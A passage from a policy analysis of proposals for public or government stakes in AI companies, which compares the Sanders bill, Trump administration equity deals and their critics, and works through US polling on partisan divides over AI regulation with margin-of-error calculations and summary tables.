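|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of a $10 million dividend | $5 million | $5 million | $500,000 |
| To block a sale that the founder wants | Yes, alone | No | No |
| To replace the directors | Only with another shareholder's help | No | No |
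| To delay a new model | Only if its directors can block the decision | No | No |

The last row matters most to anyone who supports public ownership for safety reasons. Shareholders do not normally vote on product releases. Managers decide most releases and the board decides the rest, so even with half the votes, the government could influence a release only if the company's rules sent the decision to the board. A licensing law could let the government stop a release without owning any shares.

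### The case for public ownership

Sanders makes two main arguments for public ownership. The first is that the public should share in developers' profits because they trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations without asking or paying the millions of people who produced them. The second is that a few very rich people currently decide how a technology that could change everyone's life develops, and that a public body with half the votes could block their worst decisions.

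The wealth argument fits some of the companies in the bill better than others. A developer that trained a model on millions of books has used other people's work, but Dell's computers don't depend on those books any more than other computers do. If the companies took writers' work without permission, the obvious remedy would be to pay the writers, but the bill would pay a novelist the same amount as someone who has never published anything. Sanders could fairly reply that almost everyone contributed something, since the training data included ordinary people's photographs and social media posts.

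Abdul El-Sayed wants to go further than Sanders on control. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the platform for his successful Democratic campaign in Michigan, supports the bill but also proposes that publicly appointed or elected members hold a majority of board seats at frontier AI companies. This proposal addresses a limit of the Sanders plan, because half of the votes is enough to block a decision but not to pass one. It also weakens any claim that the companies would remain largely private.

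Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take over AI companies completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an essay for the left-wing site Zeteo, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a society should not leave it to a few oligarchs. He began with a standard he attributes to Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, whose subheading offers the companies' owners $20 and bus fare, after readers took the first essay as a call to rescue them.

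Comparing AI to a weapon is a good argument against private control but a less obvious one for state control. Few people would let a company own a nuclear bomb and decide for itself how to use it. But Ackerman warns that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and a takeover would put their models directly under the government that runs it. People who share his worry about surveillance would need to know what would stop a president from using the models for it.

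In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) made a more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that a publicly owned developer could align its models with democratic values instead of profit, and pointed to the country's history of fostering space and telecommunications technology for the public good. Waiting for the markets to reject the companies would avoid a fight with successful businesses, but the state would then step in when they were worth least.

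Some advocates of public AI do not want shares in the companies. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, in an interview for Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), preferred open-source systems that communities can use and build on, so that the big companies are no longer the only suppliers. Cavello would not focus on partial ownership, partly because the companies' economic future is so uncertain. The open-source approach gives the public less money than shares would and no veto, but it does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic remaining successful.

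### State stakes as economic policy

Trump argues that public stakes would strengthen the country and give taxpayers a fair return. The government already supports important industries with grants, contracts and loans, so in his view taxpayers should share in the gains. A stake can also help protect supplies of chips and minerals the country would need in a crisis. And if people received money from AI, they might be less inclined to oppose it.

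Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, developed a more detailed version of this argument. Companies that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or energy support would give the government small non-voting stakes, with the returns going into a separate fund. The public would get something back, and the companies would gain some of the public trust they now lack. Even some strong opponents of regulation have accepted part of this. The panellists on a technology podcast described in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) rejected the 50% stake Sanders proposed but thought 5% to 10% could be a reasonable condition of doing business in America.

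The administration's existing stakes have few of the safeguards that Kalash wants. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that officials had built the portfolio without legislation and were improvising. The US government has bought stakes in private companies before, usually during a war or financial crisis and with congressional approval. Companies may also find it hard to refuse such deals. Trump announced the Intel stake days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign.

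In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Republicans of hypocrisy for accepting such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. A Republican could answer that buying shares by agreement is different from taking them through a tax. The difference is real, but it is smaller if the company agrees because it fears what the government might otherwise do.

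### Property rights and political capture

Opponents of public ownership argue first from property rights. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* argued that everyone builds on earlier work, and that borrowing from a shared culture does not give the government a claim on the result. DeHaven makes a related point about the funds that Sanders cites as models. According to Leddy, DeHaven noted that Norway and Alaska invest money from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled. AI companies, by contrast, are privately owned.

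Sanders's reply is in the bill's findings, which describe AI as a public resource because its value comes from humanity's collective intelligence. People who accept that description will see the tax as recovering something already theirs, while those who reject it will see the government taking half of a company without paying. More evidence about the technology is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because it is about who owns what. A court might well have to decide whether a tax payable only in new shares is really a tax.

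Reason's second, practical objection is that nobody knows which companies will matter in ten years, so a government that buys into today's leaders may end up protecting them. The magazine's example is Facebook, which some politicians wanted to regulate as a utility in the 2010s. The share of American teenagers using Facebook later fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. The example is weaker than it looks, because many of those teenagers were using Instagram, which belongs to the same company. A sceptic could conclude that the company was not vulnerable even though its product was.

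In June, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the fullest case against government ownership. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He argues that companies with the government as a partner would compete to please officials instead of customers, and that officials would come to protect the companies they were responsible for. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set airline routes and prices. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help reform the board, but Kahn concluded that it was too close to the airlines to save.

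But the board regulated airlines and did not own them, so its history is better evidence against tight control of prices and routes than against government shareholding. Thierer's example of US Steel is more relevant. The Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer sees political interference in a business decision, while the plant's workers may see the protection that public ownership should provide. The case does show that a government with a veto will use it for popular causes, whatever reason it gave for wanting one.

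The Sanders bill has several safeguards against capture, including a limit on members from one party and a requirement to publish the commission's votes every quarter, but these would not keep party leaders out of the selection process. If the bill had passed in June, Trump would have chosen all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by Republican leaders. From January the lists would come from Democrats, so supporters on either side should probably imagine their opponents choosing the commissioners.

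The American Action Forum also sees a problem for competition, because one commission would have half of the votes at companies that are supposed to be rivals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' conduct, but its representatives would pursue the same five goals on every board, and it is not clear how anyone could enforce the ban.

### Censorship and the joined state

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about government power than about efficiency. He fears a "corporate-government fusion" in which officials use AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He argues that America would gain little from beating China if it built a Chinese-style system of social control in the process. He expects conservatives to be among the targets and thinks the result would be much worse than the limits on social media posts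 during the pandemic.

Michael Bloomberg, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, gave a similar warning, saying that Trump's ownership plan would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*). Thierer agrees with both men and adds that a government stake would turn choices about a model's answers into political decisions.

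People who favour public ownership can reply that a handful of executives already decide what the most popular models will say, and voters cannot remove them. Sanders's commission would at least have to publish its votes. This reply has some merit, but executives cannot prosecute their critics, and users who dislike one company's model can switch to another. They would have fewer alternatives if the same public body had votes at every large developer.

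Ownership may also matter less here than Sacks and Thierer suggest. Thierer's example of government pressure on speech is Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage. The government did not own those broadcasters, but Carr could threaten them because they needed licences. AI companies also need things from the government, including contracts and export licences, so the government could still pressure them even if it were not allowed to buy shares.

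### An owner that also regulates

The federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. DeHaven argues that it cannot do these things fairly if it also owns part of the companies, and compares it to a referee with money in one of the teams. The government might favour its own companies over their competitors, or go easy on them when they break the rules.

Sanders thinks ownership would make regulation easier, because a government with half of a company's shares could influence it from inside instead of taking it to court. The bill also puts public safety ahead of profit. That would protect the commissioners, but the people receiving payments would still benefit from high share prices. If a safety rule cut the value of the fund by 10%, a payment of $1,000 would fall by about $100. The bill would therefore give every household a small financial reason to oppose the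 pause on advanced AI that Sanders wants.

Donald Kimball made a similar objection in a conservative newspaper, arguing that a government with a large stake would have an incentive never to let the companies fail (*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball 2026). Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but it does not stop Congress from using other money or an agency from helping with a generous contract.

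The most practical answer to the conflict is to give up most of the control. Kalash proposes keeping the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights, and barring its managers from any say over regulation or the companies' AI systems. The fund could then pay dividends without running the companies. But this would not satisfy Sanders or El-Sayed, who want the public to be able to stop a company from doing something dangerous. This is probably the ownership disagreement with the least room for compromise, because Sanders wants the public to have the voting rights that worry DeHaven.

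### The populist right

Sacks admitted that Sanders's proposal appeals to many people, including conservatives. He blamed that appeal on AI executives who had spent years predicting mass unemployment, and said he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax". Trump said, more cheerfully, that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

This does not mean that leading populists on the right have endorsed public ownership. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has devoted many episodes of his *War Room* programme to attacking AI companies for copyright theft, job losses and the concentration of power, according to Lichtenberg. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the Associated Press that Congress should stop further data centre development until the companies agree to pay for their own electricity and water. Bannon's complaints resemble Sanders's,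 and Hawley's demand is stricter than anything in Trump's partnership, but neither man was talking about shares in the companies.

### Who broke with their own side

Ron Johnson, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, rejected the Sanders plan for a reason that would also apply to Trump's. "I don't want the government involved in the private sector," he told Semafor (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, said the plan sounded communist. Sacks, who had worked for Trump, publicly opposed an idea that Trump soon praised. El-Sayed stayed closer to the Democratic left, but he will join Fetterman in the party's Senate caucus.

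Democrats in Congress also intend to investigate the administration's stakes, and have complained that nothing stops those stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. A Democrat could consistently support both the investigation and the Sanders bill, because the bill would give the shares to a commission with published votes. But the investigation will be easy to present as Democratic opposition to public ownership in general.

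The grid below separates four actions that are often grouped together as "government control". The second column covers stakes that a company accepts by agreement, and the third covers any legal requirement for AI companies. A dash marks an action that the speaker did not address in the remarks described above. Trump's position on binding rules is the hardest to summarise. He generally prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the accord whose signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But six months earlier, his Commerce Department had required Anthropic to obtain an export licence.

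| Speaker | Half of each company, with votes | Smaller stake by agreement | Binding rules | Pause or moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | For | Pressed for half instead | For | For, on advanced AI and data centres |
| Abdul El-Sayed, Democratic senator-elect | For, with a public majority on boards | — | For, including forced break-ups | For, on advanced AI |
| John Fetterman, Democratic senator | Against | — | — | — |
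| Spencer Ackerman, left-wing journalist | Wants complete confiscation | — | — | — |
| Donald Trump, Republican president | No commitment | For | Usually prefers voluntary terms | — |
| Ron Johnson, Republican senator | Against | Against in principle | — | — |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | — | — | For, on data centres | For, until data centres pay their own costs |
| David Sacks, former Trump adviser | Against | Against | Urges conservatives to be wary | — |
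| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | Against | Against | Accepts generally applicable rules | Calls development bans extreme |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Against | For, at 5% | His company asked Congress for more safeguards | — |
| S. Yash Kalash, policy researcher | Against government control of companies | For, with few or no votes | For | — |

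## Measuring whether voters are divided by party

Claims that voters are divided over AI usually depend on two percentages from a poll, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how many people the pollster interviewed in each party and which answers they could choose from. It also helps to know how else the two groups differ.

### The gap and its sampling error

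Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. In the poll, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor* reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 points.

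A different sample of adults would have given slightly different percentages. Pollsters express this uncertainty as a margin of error, usually at the 95% level. If they repeated the poll many times, the result would fall within the margin of the true figure about 95 times in 100. The margin in a news story normally applies to the whole sample. The margin for each party is larger because the group is smaller, and the gap between the parties combines the errors of both.

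Neither news report gives the number of people in each party, but AP-NORC's other polls allow a good estimate. In April the AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,596 adults, including 1,198 Democrats and 882 Republicans, counting independents who lean towards a party. The margin was 2.6 points for all adults, 3.8 for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans. To find the margin for a gap, square the two party margins, add them and take the square root:

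√(3.8² + 4.3²) = √32.93 ≈ 5.7 points

Adding the two parties' margins of error would overstate the error in the gap between them, because both samples are unlikely to be badly wrong in opposite directions. A smaller July poll by the AP-NORC Center (2026) reached 530 Democrats and 379 Republicans, with margins of 5.4 and 6.0 points, and the same calculation gives 8.1 points for the gap. The September sample of 2,140 people was closer in size to April's. Adjusting the April margins for that size gives an error of roughly 6 points, so the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points. Even with the larger July error, the gap would be at least 14 points.

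Readers can be confident that a larger share of Democrats than Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but only fairly confident that most Republicans thought so. The margin of error for Republicans alone was probably just under 5 points, so the true share of Republicans who held this view could have been as low as 49%.

The calculation is more exact when a pollster publishes the number of respondents from each party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In its *AI Topline* (2026), 77% of 646 Democrats and 53% of 519 Republicans said "too little", a gap of 24 points.

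The survey also had a design effect of 1.68, which measures how much precision it lost through weighting. Pollsters give extra weight to respondents from groups that answer surveys less often, to make the sample more representative. The AP-NORC Center's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), for example, describes weights based on a government population survey and the 2024 presidential vote. With a design effect of 1.68, Annenberg's 1,330 interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample.

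The error on the Annenberg gap takes four steps:

1. For each party, multiply the share who gave the answer by the share who did not, then divide by the number of people. For Democrats this is 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 646 = 0.000274, and for Republicans 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 519 = 0.000480.
2. Add the two results, which gives 0.000754.
3. Multiply by the design effect of 1.68, which gives 0.001267.
4. Take the square root and multiply by 1.96, the usual figure for a 95% margin. The result is 0.070, or 7 points.

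The gap was therefore probably between 17 and 31 points. Leaving out the design effect would reduce the margin of error to 5.4 points and make the result look more precise than it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a later file, counts 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans in the same survey, but using those party sizes would barely change the margin.

These margins don't account for question wording or how pollsters recruit respondents. An Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026 found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), a gap of 5 points, compared with 22 in the AP-NORC poll four months later. The questions were not identical, and YouGov surveys people who volunteer for its online panel, while AP-NORC invites a random sample of households. The two polls therefore can't show that the parties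 moved 17 points apart over the summer.

### Similar gaps, different divisions

The Fox News (2026) poll of 15–18 May is useful because the same 1,002 registered voters agreed across parties on one question and split on another. 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

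Fox's report does not say how many people the pollsters interviewed from each party. If they interviewed about 400 from each, the 6-point gap on protecting the public would have a margin of error of at least 5.5 points before accounting for weighting, so the true gap could be close to zero. On coordination, the gap of about 20 points would have a margin of error of about 7, and sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain either party's majority.

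The University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely voters in the state by telephone from 7 to 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said the US government should do more to regulate the use of AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The 21-point gap was almost the same as on Fox's question about other countries, but here most voters in both parties wanted more regulation. A Republican candidate in Georgia could therefore support more federal regulation without opposing most of the party's voters, while a Republican who supported an international agreement would have a harder time.

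A weakness of the Georgia question is that it treats government regulation and self-regulation as alternatives. Julie Durham, a Republican from Toccoa, told the newspaper that both the government and the companies should be accountable. Many of the 61% may agree with her, and so may some of the other respondents.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 gave a similar national result, with 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour of stricter regulation. In an April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). Neither result measures support for a particular bill.

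The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation, asked about a more specific proposal, a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. It found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support this, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. An advocacy group has a reason to choose favourable wording and publicise favourable results, but the 12-point gap is in line with the other polls. The description of the review leaves out whether reviewers could refuse a release.

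Voters in the two parties can also agree about a problem but disagree about whom they trust to deal with it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In earlier years, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. But when Pew asked 3,605 adults in March 2025 whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 54% of Republicans said they did, while 56% of Democrats said they did not. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate it effectively.

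Trusting a government to regulate is different from wanting it to regulate. A Democrat might distrust the Trump administration because she expects it to regulate too little. Her survey answer would count as a lack of trust in American regulation even if she favoured many new rules.

The table gives the share of each party that chose the answer in the second column. A negative gap means that a larger share of Republicans chose it.

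| Poll and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 76% | 54% | 22 | Same side |
| YouGov, May–June 2026, adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 | Same side |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Same side |
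| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | For stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 | Same side |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more, instead of companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 | Same side |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Same side |
| Fox News, May 2026, same voters | Coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | Opposite |
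| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025, adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 | Same side |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 | About half of each |
| Anderson and Bishop, March 2025, 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | −18 | Opposite |

Poll results are hard to classify when one party is almost evenly split. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 63% of Democrats said AI was bad for society, while Republicans called it good by 51% to 47%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two majorities are on opposite sides, but the Republican one is so small that another sample might have reversed it, so it would be more accurate to describe Republicans as split.

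Similarly, in the Georgia poll, 79% of Democrats opposed building more data centres, compared with 47% of Republicans. That 32-point gap is the widest here, but it does not mean that most Republicans wanted more data centres, because some may have had no opinion.

The parties also share some worries about AI but not others. In ABC's poll, majorities of both saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and eliminating many jobs. On economic inequality, 66% of Democrats saw a high risk, but only 36% of Republicans did. The AP-NORC poll showed a similar pattern for government priorities. Most people in both parties thought it highly important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to consider economic growth and competition with countries such as China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say this about limiting environmental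 harm. A bill on human control of AI would therefore start with broad support, but its sponsors might lose that support by adding environmental rules for data centres.

### Whether party causes the gap

A gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers may have a cause other than party. Suppose that in both parties, 80% of people who distrust big companies want strict regulation of AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. The only difference is that 65% of Democrats distrust big companies, while 35% of Republicans do. Then 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans would want strict regulation.

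Support for strict regulation would be 66% among Democrats (65% of 80 plus 35% of 40) and 54% among Republicans (35% of 80 plus 65% of 40). This 12-point gap matches the one in the Massachusetts poll, even though a Democrat and a Republican with the same view of big companies would be equally likely to support regulation.

Researchers look for such explanations by comparing people who are similar in other respects. Eichen and colleagues took account of race, education, gender identity, income, age and ideology, and found that any remaining difference between the parties in support for strict regulation was small enough to be due to chance.

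Their result is good evidence against the idea that Americans in early 2025 simply took their view of AI regulation from their party. It doesn't prove that party had no influence, because a real but modest effect can fail to reach statistical significance, especially in a poll of ordinary size. The choice to include ideology also makes a considerable difference. Calculations with and without it are both valid, but they answer different questions. If some people call themselves conservative because they are Republicans, then comparing only people with the same ideology removes part of the influence of party. But leaving ideology out would credit party with opinions about business and government that many people held before they chose a party.

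Other surveys also point to influences besides party. In Fox's May poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public before innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. This 22-point gap by age was larger than the 6-point gap by party on the same question. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that opinions did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

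The explanation for a gap between the parties matters to someone who wants to change opinions, but an elected official may reasonably care more about the raw figures. A Republican in Congress who needs to win a primary has to win over Republican voters with their actual ages, incomes and views of business. If most of them oppose a bill, it does not help him much that they might support it if they resembled Democrats in everything but party.

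### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has persuaded most voters that it would handle AI well. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party on the issue, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party chose neither.

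The Democrats had not gained an advantage from Trump's unpopularity on AI. In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, nearly three times the share who trusted the Democrats more. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters earlier in the year also found a lack of trust in both parties, according to The Washington Times (2026).

In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would better handle AI, and 51% named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Only about 3% named neither party, so the poll shows almost none of the distrust that AP-NORC found. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party, compared with about half in the AP-NORC poll. Many of them may just have preferred it to the Democrats, so the Fox figures alone could make Republican voters seem more confident in their party on AI than they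 are.

### How much AI weighed in the midterms

MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that in the NBC News exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The 26-point gap is in how much the subject mattered to voters, not in what they wanted the government to do about it. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her water supply may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

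Voters can call as many issues as they like a "major factor", so it is an easy standard to meet. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). Just over half said so of AI data centres (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). The NBC and CBS figures are probably not independent, since NBC conducted its exit poll jointly with other news organisations.

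Few voters, however, name AI when they have to choose between issues. In the news company Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named AI as their most important issue and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. AI may have become more important to voters after the July attack on Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed, but the exit poll can't be used to measure any change because AI was not among the six options voters had for the country's most important problem. The economy came first with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 33%, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

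It is also difficult to tell whether AI changed anyone's vote. Most people who opposed having a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, and CBS concluded that this opposition had helped Democratic candidates. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Many of the Democrats who cited data centres would presumably have voted for their party anyway. The clearest evidence would come from surveying the same people before and after they heard about the issue to see whether they changed their choice.

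### Division in a country with more parties

Suppose a hypothetical country has five main parties, and the share of each party's voters who support an AI licence is 74%, 71%, 68%, 66% and 45%. The 29-point gap between the highest and lowest can make the country look deeply divided, even though four of the five groups are within 8 points of each other. A government could pass the licence easily if the least supportive party had a tenth of the voters, but that party could probably stop the bill if it had a third of them and sat in the governing coalition. A useful report would give each party's figure and its share of the vote.

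For comparison, there is also survey data on party supporters in Germany, though not on their views of government control. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about adjusting what AI systems produce for four aims: making answers accurate, preventing harm, reducing bias, and presenting society as it ought to be. They recorded each person's party, ideology, experience with AI and views on free speech.

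The researchers expected a different party pattern in each country. American Republicans have often called the moderation of online speech censorship, so the researchers thought Republicans would resist the last two aims but might accept safety measures. In Germany, they expected supporters of the Greens, who have campaigned for strong rules on disinformation and hate speech, to favour all four aims. They did not expect consistent differences among supporters of the other German parties, because parties there disagree less about digital policy.

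People in both the United States and Germany supported accuracy and safety as aims for AI more than reducing bias or promoting an ideal society. Americans supported all four aims more than Germans did. Political ideology had more influence on Americans' views about whether AI should promote an ideal society, while experience with AI and attitudes to free speech explained more of the differences among Germans.

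The broad support for safety resembles the results of American polls on protecting the public. But a company can make its chatbot more accurate or less biased without a law requiring it, so a German who supports these changes might still oppose giving the state power over AI developers. To compare the two countries on government control, pollsters would need to ask both publics about the same measure, such as a licensing rule that lets officials block a model's release, and publish the answers by party.

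## How answers change with the question and the party in power

Even within one country, polls on government control often ask about quite different things. In June 2026, 69% of Americans in one poll supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. A month later, CNBC reported that only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies. Most of that 50-point gap almost certainly comes from the difference in questions rather than a change in opinion over a month. Answers can also change when the question stays the same, because people know which party runs the government and may know which politician is behind a proposal.

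### Ownership by the public or by the government

The 69% comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the polling company Verasight, which began the survey on the day Sanders released the text of his bill. Verasight told 849 adults that "a Senator" had proposed legislation requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Respondents could support or oppose this, strongly or somewhat, but had no option to say they were unsure.

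The polling newsletter Opinion Today's *July 21, 2026* (2026) summarises CNBC's All-America poll, which asked voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government, in CNBC's words, "to own a portion of U.S.-based companies". In the poll, 19% said it was, 49% said it was not, and 32% were undecided.

Verasight told respondents which industry would pay, how much and who would benefit, but not that a government commission would vote the shares or that existing shareholders would get nothing in return. CNBC told voters who the owner would be, but its summary mentions no industry, stake size or public benefit. Someone who dislikes AI companies and distrusts Washington could easily say yes to Verasight's question and no to CNBC's.

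The lack of an "unsure" option explains only part of the difference. If 32% of Verasight's respondents had also been undecided, drawn proportionally from supporters and opponents, support would have been 47% instead of 69%, still far above CNBC's 19%.

Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) is better evidence about wording, because the same people answered both a specific and a general question in August 2025. The pollster first told them that Intel, "a financially troubled maker of computer chips", would give the government 10% of its stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants. Of these voters, 43% favoured the deal and 38% opposed it. The pollster then asked whether it was appropriate for the federal government to "take a significant ownership stake in a private company", and 23% said yes and 56% said no. So at least 20% of the voters must have favoured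 the Intel deal without agreeing that such stakes are appropriate.

Those voters' answers may have been consistent. They may have thought that 10% was too small to be "significant", or that a company receiving $9 billion of public money owed something in return. The wording also differed, with Intel "giving" the stock in the first question and the government "taking" it in the second. The Intel question also mentioned President Trump, which probably attracted some voters and put off others.

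Support for the deal also did not mean support for lasting control. When Napolitan asked what should happen next, 43% wanted the government to sell the stock as quickly as possible, and 32% wanted it to keep the stock "so that it can influence the company's direction". The poll offered no option for voters who wanted the government to keep the shares for the dividends without influencing the company.

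A few days before the Napolitan survey, Plymouth Union Public (PUP) Research asked 600 people whether the government "should have a stake" in companies that matter to national security and get public money. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62% were in favour. PUP conducted the poll on the day Trump announced the Intel stake, but the newspaper describes the question as being about a whole class of companies, not Intel specifically. The question included two reasons for a stake, security and public money, that were not in Napolitan's general question.

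Republicans' answers varied just as widely. In the PUP poll, 83% of them favoured a stake. The next month, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked about the government taking a stake in private companies, and Republicans favoured the idea by only 44% to 36% (*Optimism Drops, While Trump & GOP Maintain Issue Trust with Midterm Voters*). People could therefore cite a recent poll to argue either that Republicans had embraced state ownership or that they remained doubtful.

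| Poll | What people judged | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | AI companies transferring half of their stock to a public fund | 69% | 32% | Not offered |
| CNBC, July 2026 | The federal government owning part of American companies | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | The government taking a "significant" stake in a private company | 23% | 56% | 20% |
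| Napolitan, same voters | Intel giving the government 10% for about $9 billion in grants | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| PUP, August 2025 | A stake in security firms that receive taxpayer support | 62% | — | — |

A poll about a single proposal also cannot show whether people would prefer a different one. Just Capital's *The Just Report* describes a 2026 survey in which 65% of Americans, including 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. In nearly every group, the most popular way to provide it was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest adults leaned towards ownership stakes and similar measures. Some of Verasight's 69% may have wanted the money and accepted the only method the poll offered.

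Journalists then changed the wording again. The technology site TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reported 69% support for "forcing" companies to hand over stock and gave the sample as 1,690 adults, though only about half of them answered that version. The article warned that the word "forced" could affect answers, but Verasight had written "require". In an article about the Sanders plan, Schena (2026) rephrased the question to describe "a government-run fund" and reported that about seven in ten Americans who "were asked this question" had said yes. The question they answered described a fund "owned by the American public", and the contrast with CNBC's result suggests that mentioning the government might have reduced support somewhat. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* also changed the description, to a sovereign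 wealth fund, but printed one version of the question in full, so readers could check the wording.

### Opinion before and after Trump's return

In the PUP result, 83% of Republicans favoured government stakes and 51% of Democrats opposed them, which looks odd given the Republicans' reputation as the party of free enterprise. The Republican majority is far too large to be a sampling accident, but the Democratic one could be. The sample of 600 probably included no more than 250 Democrats, which gives a margin of error of at least 6 points, so it would be safer to say that Democrats were split.

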